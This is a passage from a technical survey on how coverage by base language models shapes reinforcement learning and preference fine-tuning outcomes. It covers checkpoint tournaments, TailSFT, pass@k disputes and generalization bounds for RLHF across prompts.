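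Another experiment varied the path length from 8 to 24 intermediate steps. At every length, 5% of the graphs had a rule too difficult to learn and a number of two-way choices proportional to the path length. Guessing each choice adds about 0.14 to the average KL at the shortest length and 0.42 at the longest. In 16 training runs, the final KL grew linearly with length, while the coverage profile did not change.

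The researchers designed both tasks to separate KL from coverage, so the experiments show that the two can diverge, but not how often they do in ordinary pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Models with lower pretraining loss had higher single-attempt success after reinforcement learning, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. They also had higher success over several attempts before reinforcement learning, though this correlation was weaker. Large increases in scale may improve both loss and coverage, even if the two conflict late in a single training run.

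### Training and selecting models for coverage

The main theorem assumes exact maximum likelihood, but real training uses variants of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each example or batch. *The Coverage Principle* proves that a model trained with the simplest variant can have a coverage profile of order H/(T·log N) after T steps. On some prompts the gradient grows with the length of the response, so the step size must be small to keep training stable, which slows learning from the other prompts.

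Dividing each batch's gradient by its norm plus a constant removes this dependence on length, though the proof requires large batches. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that Adam, a common optimizer that also rescales gradients, may have a similar benefit. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) removes the factor H without batches by shrinking the step size when the gradient is large. Its proof assumes that each prompt has one correct response and that a linear model can score each correct next token above the alternatives by some margin γ.

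Another remedy changes how the model generates text. The model updates its parameters after every token during training, and it takes a similar gradient step after each token it samples during generation, making that token more likely. It restores the original parameters once the response is complete. For linear models, the resulting coverage bound also does not depend directly on length.

#### Choosing a checkpoint

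Developers save many checkpoints during training and often keep the one with the lowest cross-entropy. They cannot simply keep the one with the best coverage profile, because computing the profile requires π_D(y|x), and a dataset contains responses sampled from π_D but not their probabilities. If a model gives a response probability 10^-50, its coverage of that response is perfect if π_D also gives it 10^-50, but very poor if π_D gives it 10^-20. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because the unknown entropy of the data is the same for every model. The profile can be estimated when the training text comes from another language model whose probabilities are available.

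*The Coverage Principle* proposes a tournament that compares checkpoints with each other instead of with π_D:

1. For each pair of checkpoints π and π', compute the share of held-out examples to which π' gives at least N times as much probability as π does.
2. Record the largest such share for each π over all its rivals.
3. Select the checkpoint whose largest share is smallest.

For the two models in the table, with N = 4, the equal split gives the 10% of responses that follow the rarer rule five times as much probability as the 90/10 split does. The 90/10 split never gives a response more than 1.8 times as much probability as the equal split does. The tournament therefore selects the equal split, while cross-entropy selects the 90/10 split. On the graph task, the tournament also selected checkpoints with better best-of-N performance than the checkpoint with the lowest KL.

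The tournament does not require realizability, but its guarantee is loose. For N = 10,000, one version bounds the selected checkpoint's Cov_1,000,000 by the best checkpoint's Cov_100 plus about 0.01 and a term that shrinks as 1/n, up to a constant factor. A more elaborate version removes the 0.01 by also sampling responses from the checkpoints, but it requires one checkpoint to be close to π_D everywhere.

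When a program can check the answers, a developer can directly measure how often a model succeeds within N draws. This can be a fairer test than the coverage profile, which counts a right answer as a failure if the model reaches it through reasoning that is common in the data but rare under the model.

#### Skipping examples the model has already learned

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) changes the supervised fine-tuning that often follows pretraining. Like pretraining, supervised fine-tuning uses maximum likelihood, so it keeps raising the probability of responses that the model already gives often enough. TailSFT skips the examples in each batch whose loss has fallen most since fine-tuning began and trains on the rest.

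The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B, an open model, on sets of mathematics and coding examples. Compared with standard fine-tuning, TailSFT raised the success rate within 16 draws in 15 of 18 combinations of training set and test. The largest gain was on CruxEval-O, which tests how well a model predicts the output of programs, where the rate rose from 24% to 41%. Single-draw accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, but models trained with TailSFT did better after reinforcement learning.

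Better training methods cannot fully make up for too little data. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that with fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, any pretraining algorithm does no better in the worst case than uniform guessing on a share ε of prompts. Uniform guessing produces the correct 100-token response with a probability of about 10^-470. With more data by only a logarithmic factor, ordinary pretraining with an adaptive step size reduces the average error to ε. In this worst case, there is therefore at most a narrow range of data sizes at which the model has not solved the hard prompts but covers them well enough for sampling to find the answers.

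## Does coverage predict what fine-tuning achieves in real language models?

Tests of coverage in real language models mostly use mathematics, code and puzzle problems, because a program can check the answers. To estimate coverage, researchers sample many responses to each prompt from the base model and count the correct ones. They usually report pass@k, the share of prompts for which at least one of k responses is correct. Pass@k equals the success rate of best-of-k sampling with a perfect reward. As before, p(x) is the base model's probability of answering prompt x correctly.

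### What the theory predicts

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every response in a group fails, all the results are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A group of eight contains a correct response 57% of the time if each response has a 0.1 probability of being correct, 8% of the time if that probability is 0.01, and 0.08% of the time if it is 0.0001.

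Success after training should therefore rise with p(x), and training should stall where p(x) is far below one divided by the number of responses sampled. Raising p(x) beforehand, for example with worked solutions, should help. Malladi and colleagues suggest measuring pass@k with k close to the number of responses sampled per prompt during training.

The KL penalty rarely limits success in these experiments. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001. If this coefficient is 1/η, the regularized optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1000 (about 10^434). An exact optimizer would then answer almost every question correctly, so any failure to learn would have to come from sampling or optimization.

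These predictions concern response coverage. D² coverage limits the errors in an estimated reward, but here a program supplies the reward, so there is nothing to estimate. None of these studies tests the 1/ε and 1/ε² rates, which would require measuring regularized suboptimality as the number of labels grows. The experiments with HyPO and on-policy DPO did use preferences, but they compared methods without varying coverage separately. Even for response coverage, *The Coverage Principle* proves that best-of-N needs a good coverage profile but leaves open what reinforcement learning needs at a minimum.

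### Changing the base model's probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They changed the probability of one target behavior and then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded only that behavior. In one task, the target was a film quote about a box of chocolates. To add coverage, they fine-tuned each model on a mixture of 20% target quote and 80% other film quotes. The other task was a competition problem about counting the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and they added coverage by fine-tuning on the correct solution.

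The table gives the probability of the target before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task and model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Coverage added, before | Coverage added, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Quote, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Quote, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.0% | 92.5% |
| Quote, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 42.8% | 100% |
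| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 26.6% | 85.9% |

The quote results match the predictions closely. Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, never produced the quote in 10,000 samples and learned nothing until the researchers added coverage. They also trained a version of each model to avoid the target, and all these versions stayed at 0%.

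The mathematics result is harder to explain by coverage alone. The unmodified model started at 3.9%, slightly above the level from which Qwen2-7B learned the quote almost perfectly, yet it stalled near 10%. Clay and colleagues attribute the stall to a lack of correct samples, but at 3.9% about 27% of groups of eight would contain at least one. The difference may also come from the structure of the tasks, because the quote is a single string and reinforcing one success directly raises the chance of the next, while correct answers to a mathematics problem can come from many different derivations. The accuracy estimates are also rough, since they rest on 128 samples, of which 5 were correct before training and 13 after.

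#### Credit for partial progress

Clay and colleagues then rewarded partial progress. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each mathematics response for five steps of the solution, with later steps worth more. With this reward, the unmodified model rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, slightly higher than the model with added coverage. For the quote, they rewarded similarity to the target string, and Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%.

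A model can learn this way because once it often completes the first step, responses that also complete the second become common enough to reinforce. It doesn't need to find a complete solution by chance. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, improving much on the base model can take exponentially many reward queries when only final answers are rewarded.

Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviors with vanishing probability in the base model. However, the runs that succeeded started with success rates of 0.5% and 3.9%. Qwen3-8B had no observed successes at the start and still had none after training with partial credit. The mathematics model trained to avoid the answer also stayed at zero, though its average reward rose to about 0.6, the score for completing all five steps without the right final answer. Writing a detailed reward also requires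 knowing the steps of the solution in advance.

### When a model knows the steps but not the solution

A model may be able to perform every step of a solution but never produce the full solution. *Primitives and Paths* tests this case with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem requires two to four operations and includes both kinds. The paper first trained three small models on the separate operations, then gave some of them 100 or 300 examples of combined problems, and then applied the same GRPO training to all.

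The table shows results on 150 held-out problems with 64 samples each. The figures after training are averages over three runs.

| Model | Combined examples | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% | 45% | 18% | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% | 99% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
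| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5% | 31% | 7% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19% | 87% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 48% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55% | 98% | 63% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Before reinforcement learning, every model in the table performed the separate operations almost perfectly, but the models without combined examples got no combined answers right in 9,600 attempts each. Nearly all of those answers would have been right if errors at each step had been independent. Accuracy on separate skills is therefore a poor predictor of the probability of a complete solution, and two of the three models could not learn without some complete solutions to reinforce.

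Gemma is the exception. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to learn a method that solved about half the held-out problems. A prediction based on the held-out problems alone would have been wrong, because reinforcement learning depends on success on the training prompts, and what the model learns from them can transfer to other prompts.

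Being able to perform each operation separately wasn't strictly necessary either. Models trained on only one operation and then on 300 combined examples still failed at the other operation alone, but they solved 2% to 9% of the combined problems within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised their single-attempt success from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. The paper acknowledges that it has not shown that measuring separate skills improves predictions based on complete solutions.

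*Primitives and Paths* also describes a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions f and g separately and then learned the combination f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning. The exact optimum cannot give probability to a response that has none under the reference policy, but a trained network can learn easy combinations first, which makes harder ones likely enough to sample.

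### Starting from earlier checkpoints

Bansal and colleagues let coverage vary naturally by starting reinforcement learning at different points in pretraining. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They trained these checkpoints with GRPO, supervised fine-tuning, or one after the other.

In a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K, the elementary mathematics test, from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone matched the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Before that point, some runs failed while others that differed only in random seed succeeded, and the 18% comes from a successful run.

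On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, reinforcement learning alone lagged behind the standard sequence throughout pretraining. As one remedy, Bansal and colleagues tried a model four times as large. It was more accurate both before and after reinforcement learning, but gained no more from the training than the smaller model did. They also added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining, which produced a much larger gain. This fits the prediction that raising coverage beforehand helps, though the extra text may have improved the model in other ways too.

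Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. This correlation is weaker evidence than the experiments that changed coverage directly, because later checkpoints are better at almost everything.

Bansal and colleagues compared training with 5 and 64 responses per prompt on easy and hard questions, where hard meant that the base model got at most 8 of 64 attempts right. With 64 responses, models learned more from each question, but final accuracy was similar, and training with 5 often needed less computation. Once a model solves enough of its training questions, sampling more responses to each may add little.

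### Does reinforcement learning only amplify what the base model can do?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

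In one of their own runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training for 450 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, produces about 230 responses per training problem, so 256 attempts is a reasonable measure of what training could have found. Five other algorithms gave similar results early in training.

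Yue and colleagues also found that another Qwen2.5-7B model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition before reinforcement learning and 19 afterwards, and all 19 were among the original 23. They conclude that current methods make existing solutions more likely but do not teach new kinds of reasoning.

#### Why the theory does not predict a decline

Amplification alone would not lower pass@k. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the exact regularized optimum does not lower pass@k for any k, because it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^η on every prompt. The decline must therefore come from the training process, in which updates for one problem also change the model's answers to others.

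*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes that training favors strategies that work on the training problems, which makes test questions that need a different strategy harder to solve. In its experiments, a Qwen model trained on mathematics went from solving 23 problems on AIME 2025 to solving 25, with 1,024 attempts per problem, while a Gemma model went from 20 to 18. On a set of 377 programming problems, a model trained on both mathematics and code failed on 22 that its base model had solved and solved 12 that its base model had not.

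Adding a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point did not prevent such losses in an experiment by Yue and colleagues. With a coefficient of 0.001, single-attempt accuracy was similar to that without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower.

#### Longer training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in 2025 that longer training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Their method, ProRL, starts from a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It uses a KL penalty and other measures to keep responses varied, and periodically resets the reference policy, which weakens the overall penalty in stages.

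Wu and colleagues tested ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The table shows the share of questions solved in four kinds of puzzle.

| Puzzle | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts tested | Base, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Coloring 20-vertex graphs | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
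| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On about 3,400 questions in mathematics, science, code and other subjects, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model had not, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. Losses also exceeded gains in all the other model comparisons, though both were small for models with 14 billion parameters (for example, 23 losses and 8 gains on nearly 3,000 questions).

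Bansal and colleagues report a clearer expansion. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to their pretraining checkpoints, pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They argue that the earlier fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, causes the narrowing. That explanation cannot fully account for the results of Yue and colleagues, who also applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments. Part of the difference may come from the number of attempts, since a base model often needs more than 32 to catch up with the model trained by reinforcement learning.

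#### Why zero successes do not mean zero probability

The base model solved every dice puzzle when given 8,192 attempts per question, but four attempts would have suggested that it could not solve any. Wu and colleagues note that after n failures in a row, one can be 95% confident only that the probability of success is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For 8,192 attempts, this limit is 0.00037. A model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts on average would still fail all 8,192 attempts 44% of the time.

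Language models give every response some positive probability, so no finite test can show that a correct response was impossible before training. But many tests, including those of Yue and colleagues, discard the least likely tokens at each step. A response can then have probability zero in the test even though the model could produce it during training.

Chance also affects counts of gains and losses. If two identical models each solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts, exactly one of them will solve it 46% of the time. Such errors should produce about as many gains as losses, so they cannot explain 175 losses against 48 gains. They matter more in small comparisons. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that on AIME 2024, the model trained with reinforcement learning failed to solve two problems that the base model had solved, one three times in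 1,024 attempts and the other once. If the base model's true success rate on the second problem is one in 1,024, it would fail to solve that problem in a repeat test about 37% of the time.

Allowing many attempts can also create the opposite error, because a model can guess the right answer. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for five of six on AIME 2024.

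The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. If fine-tuning raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to nearly one, that is amplification in the theory, because correct responses already had positive probability. But for someone who can sample only a few responses, the model can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

#### Recent results

Work from late 2026 has not settled the question. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve 29 GSM8K problems that it had answered wrongly when it always chose the most likely token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts, but these problems were well within its reach, since a single random attempt was right 23.5% of the time. The paper also finds that much longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

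*What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can solve. It reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-question test, that drop would be one question.

Training on solutions from outside the model can expand coverage more reliably than reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. On Minerva, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@256 from 63.2% to 66.9%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.2%. With one attempt, reinforcement learning scored higher, 40.8% to 36.0%.

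Cai and colleagues combine the two approaches. In each of three rounds, they find problems that the model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then apply GRPO. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method also changes which problems the model trains on, so the teacher's solutions may not account for the whole gain. The result still fits the coverage theory, because the new solutions came from the teacher before reinforcement learning made them more common.

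## Do the guarantees extend to new prompts from the training distribution?

The theorems apply to new prompts, because they define suboptimality as an average over fresh draws from μ. But good coverage of responses is not enough to make that average small. Training prompts are a small sample of the prompts a model will later receive. If a million prompts were equally likely and a developer drew 100,000 of them for training, about 90% of later prompts would be new.

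If the density ratio is at most C, the learned reward's average squared error under a new policy is at most C times its average squared error on reference data. Both averages are over the same prompts, so the ratio limits only how much the error grows when the responses change. The average on reference data includes prompts for which the learner has no labels, and a bounded density ratio does not by itself make the error small on those prompts.

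### A thousand separate prompts

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts, each like the mathematics question whose correct response has probability 0.01 under the reference policy. Treat all wrong answers to a prompt as one response, and let the rewards for different prompts be unrelated. At η = 5, the optimal policy makes the correct response about 60 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the wrong one about 0.4 times as likely. C* is therefore about 60, whether there are 1,000 prompts or one.

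D² coverage, by contrast, grows with the number of prompts when rewards are unrelated. In that case, the D²_π* that Zhao, Ji and colleagues use is the sum of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompt-response pairs. Each prompt contributes about 60.4, so the total over 1,000 prompts is about 60,400.

For a table of unrelated rewards, the sharper analysis by Ji and colleagues gives a sample complexity of about η/ε times this sum. At ε = 0.01, that is about 30 million labels, or 30,000 per prompt, omitting constants and logarithms. A learner facing only one of these prompts would also need about 30,000, so labels for the other 999 prompts don't help.

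When there are far more prompts than labels, most prompts have none. Suppose a new prompt has 100 possible answers, each with reference probability 0.01, and any of them could be correct. Without further information, every policy has the same expected reward, so the learner does best to keep the reference policy. That policy's regularized suboptimality is about 0.17 at η = 5, even if the learner has solved a million other prompts perfectly, and C* is still 60.

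An average guarantee can also hide such failures. A policy with an average regularized suboptimality of 0.01 could be optimal on 94% of these prompts and have learned nothing on the other 6%.

### What carries over between prompts

Learning transfers when the same unknown quantities determine the rewards for many prompts. In the simplest case, the learner can already recognize a correct answer to any prompt and only has to learn the reward for a correct answer. The reward is w times a feature that equals 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, where w is one unknown weight between 0 and 1, the same for every prompt.

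The next table compares this reward class with separate rewards for each pair. The last column gives the general KL-PCB bound, η·D²_π*·log N_R/ε, for η = 5 and ε = 0.01, again omitting constants. N_R is the covering number at a precision of 0.01.

| Reward class | C* | D²_π* | log N_R | General bound on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate reward for each pair | 60 | 60,400 | 7,800 | 240 billion |
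| One shared weight | 60 | 60 | 3.9 | 120,000 |

The reference policy, the prompts and the optimal policy are the same in both rows. With a shared weight, the bound doesn't depend on the number of prompts.

If a feature already identifies correct answers to new prompts, little is left to learn. A more realistic class would combine many weaker features, such as whether the units match or whether the answer satisfies the original equation. With d features, the average leverage on reference data is d and log N_R grows in proportion to d, so neither depends directly on the number of prompts. The theorems assume such features, which for a language model would have to come from pretraining.

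Realizability justifies applying the learned weights to a new prompt. Suppose each function in the reward class scores the longer of two answers higher, or lower, by the same amount on every prompt. But the true reward is 1 for the longer answer and 0 for the shorter on 90% of prompts, and the reverse on the other 10%. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, least squares estimates that the longer answer is worth 0.8 more. At η = 5, the learned policy then gives the longer answer 98% of the time on every prompt, including the 10% where the shorter answer is better. More data would not correct this, because the estimate converges to 0.8.

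#### Does good coverage make rewards generalize?

Zhao, Ye and colleagues write that a model with good coverage "can generalize well to unseen contexts and actions", and that the learned reward also needs good coverage to generalize. Whether this is true depends on what coverage means. In their introduction, they describe it as the reference policy's ability to write diverse responses to a wide range of prompts. As evidence, they cite the strong performance of best-of-N sampling in conversation and the fact that reference policies can solve most mathematics problems in several attempts. Both facts concern finding a good response to a given prompt, so they don't show that a reward learned on some prompts is accurate on others.

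The statement does hold for their formal definition, all-policy D², because D² depends on the reward class as well as on the reference policy. In the example with 1,000 prompts, all-policy D² is 100,000 for separate rewards and 100 for a shared weight. Assuming a small D² therefore partly means assuming that rewards generalize, and a developer can't establish that D² is small by showing that the reference policy produces varied responses.

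### Raising a response that is not in the data

Song and colleagues give a small example of shared features at work. There is one prompt with three responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Their features are

φ(y1) = (1, 0), φ(y2) = (1/2, 1/2), φ(y3) = (0, 1).

The reward weights are 1 and 10, so the three rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make y1 the best response and contradict its conclusion.) The dataset compares only y1 and y2, so the best response never appears in it.

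With enough comparisons, the learner learns that y2's reward is 4.5 higher than y1's. The features of y2 lie halfway between those of y1 and y3, so a linear reward must rise by another 4.5 from y2 to y3. At η = 1, the resulting policy outputs y3 98.9% of the time and y2 1.1%. DPO reaches the same policy if it is restricted to linear softmax policies with these features.

This may explain some cases in which DPO lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. In the example, y2 wins about 99% of its comparisons, yet its probability falls from 33% to 1.1% because the fitted reward is higher for y3. This is correct if the true reward is linear. But if y3 were actually worthless, the comparisons between y1 and y2 would be the same, and the learner would still choose y3 98.9% of the time.

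The same reasoning applies across prompts, because the features describe a prompt and response together. Suppose two responses to a new prompt have features (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). The comparisons between y1 and y2 show that the second weight exceeds the first by 9, so the second response's reward is higher by 3.6. But if the new responses have features (0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2), their rewards differ by half the sum of the weights, which those comparisons do not determine.

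The feature covariance that Kim and colleagues use captures this distinction. It averages the variation within each prompt over all prompts, so data from one prompt can cover a direction that matters at another. If the features don't vary along a direction at any training prompt, that direction isn't covered at any prompt.

#### With and without shared features

Song and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation with 100 responses described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses and left the best response out. Both DPO and a method with an explicit reward model raised the probability of the omitted response, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell.

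DPO also raised the average probability of responses outside the data in their experiment described earlier, where responses shared no features. The 500 responses had independent random rewards, and the comparisons covered only half of them, so DPO had no information about which of the others were good. Both experiments use a single prompt, so they support the mechanism but do not test transfer between prompts.

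### From a good reward to a good policy

Zhao, Ye and colleagues assume a planning oracle that can compute the best policy for an estimated reward at any prompt from μ, including new ones. The policy therefore generalizes whenever the estimated reward does. Without such an oracle, even a perfect reward model doesn't guarantee good responses to new prompts.

A developer could use rejection sampling to approximate the oracle on a new prompt. For the mathematics question at η = 5, this takes about 60 draws from the reference policy for each answer, and the reward model has to score every draw. Developers usually want a trained network that answers in one attempt. That network is trained on other prompts, so the network itself has to generalize.

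In an extreme case, the learner has the true reward for every prompt and response, but its policy stores a separate adjustment for each training prompt. The policy can reach the optimum on all of those prompts, but it will still behave exactly like the reference policy on a new one. Its loss there is again about 0.17, even with no error in the reward.

Methods that search directly over a class of policies Π, such as χPO, account for part of this problem. Their bounds apply to performance on new prompts and include a log|Π| term. The bounds still assume that Π contains the target policy and that training finds the exact minimizer of the loss.

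#### Training a policy on a sample of prompts

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, criticize earlier theory for treating policy optimization as an exact step. They isolate the question of new prompts by assuming that the learner can see the true reward of every response to n training prompts. Rewards are linear, and a single weight vector θ determines the policy at every prompt. With η absorbed into the reward, the gradient of the training objective is

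V(θ)·(θ* − θ),

where V(θ) is the average feature covariance of the policy over the training prompts, and θ* are the optimal weights.

If V(θ) is invertible, the gradient is zero only at θ*. A finite set of prompts is then enough to find the exact optimum for all prompts, because the rewards have no noise and the training prompts together determine every weight. The theorem requires the average variance over μ to be at least σ in every direction, for every policy. If the feature vector has ten entries and length at most 1, σ cannot exceed 0.1. If the optimal weight vector also has length at most 5, the theorem requires at least 1.8 million prompts to limit the chance of failure to 5%.

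Li and colleagues also analyse the case where the training prompts miss some directions. They assume that the part of any feature vector outside the covered directions shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Regularized suboptimality is then of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms. Their analysis adds a term of order T^(−1/4) for ordinary gradient ascent with T steps, and one of order T^(−1/8) for a stochastic version that uses one prompt per step. With 1,000 prompts, reducing the added term to 1/√n would take about a million steps in the first case and a trillion in the second.

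The theorem relies heavily on the coverage assumption. It doesn't apply if every prompt has its own features, because the uncovered part of a new prompt's features then never shrinks. The error bound also depends on dimension through k, the number of directions the training prompts cover, although Li and colleagues describe it as dimension-free. Its constant contains the inverse of the smallest positive variance in any direction. Since the features have limited length, that variance is at most of order 1/k, so the bound is at least of order √(k/n).

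Their simulations with 24 and 32 features agree with the 1/√n rate. For real networks, the evidence comes from held-out problems, such as those the Gemma model learned to solve in the digit-string experiment. Its policy clearly learned something that applied to new prompts, but the experiment does not show whether linear features describe it.

### How well do measurements on a sample of prompts predict performance?

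Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, ask how far a measurement of a policy could be from the true regularized objective when a developer uses a learned reward and samples K responses to each of n prompts. This gap differs from suboptimality because a poor policy can have a small gap if its performance is measured accurately.

The measurement also estimates the KL penalty from samples. Let ℓ = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). A few responses can have extreme values of ℓ, so developers often clip it to the range from −τ to τ. For a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1, Tang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most the sum of three terms:

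1. Sampling error: (1 + 2τ/η)·[ √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)) ].
2. Reward error: √(C(π)·v), where v is the average squared error of the learned reward on reference data and C(π) is the average of π/π_ref under π.
3. Clipping error: (1/η)·E_π[ max(|ℓ| − τ, 0) ].

The second term assumes that the reward model's training prompts also come from μ. For the optimal policy in the mathematics example at η = 5, C(π*) is about 36, so if v is 0.0001, the reward error is at most 0.06. Like C*, C(π*) is the same for one prompt or a thousand. The difficulty of learning rewards for many prompts enters the bound through v, which is an average over all prompts, including those the reward model never saw. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that v usually can't be determined from comparisons, and they derive no rule for how many preference labels to collect.

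The next table shows the sampling term at η = 5, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Bound on sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | Unlimited | 0.14 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.10 |

Extra responses cannot make up for having too few prompts. Even with perfect knowledge of the policy's behavior on 1,000 prompts, the error bound is still 0.14, which is large compared with the optimum's objective value of 0.18. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual error may be much smaller.

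Clipping makes the sampling term smaller but changes the quantity being measured, and more data do not remove the resulting error. Tang and colleagues show that the best τ for their bound clips a share of responses equal to twice the sum of the two square roots. That share is about 13% with 1,000 prompts and eight responses each, and 7% with 8,000 prompts and one response each. Choosing τ from the same sample is only a heuristic, because the theorem treats τ as fixed in advance.

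The theorem also assumes that the policy is fixed in advance. A second version lets the choice of policy depend on the data, but adds a term inside both square roots. If the policy is chosen from M checkpoints, this term is log M. With 8,000 prompts, one response each and 100 checkpoints, the bound on sampling error rises from 0.10 to 0.15. If the parameters are trained on the measured prompts, the extra term depends on how far training moves the distribution of parameters from one chosen beforehand. When this term exceeds about 2n, the bound is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

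#### More prompts or more responses?

If every response requires the same resources and the total number of responses nK is fixed, the bound is smallest at K = 1, because each additional response to an old prompt replaces a response to a new one.

Processing a prompt also has a cost, which a developer pays only once however many responses the model writes. Let c be the cost of processing a prompt divided by the cost of one response. Tang and colleagues show that the best K is then

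max(1, c^(2/3)).

If the prompt is a long document and the answer is one line, c might be 8, which gives K = 4. When the prompt requires fewer resources than the response, K = 1 is still best.

This rule ignores how much results actually vary. A refinement separates σ_p², the variance between prompts of their average result, from σ_r², the average variance among responses to the same prompt. It recommends K of about

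max(1, √(c·σ_r²/σ_p²)).

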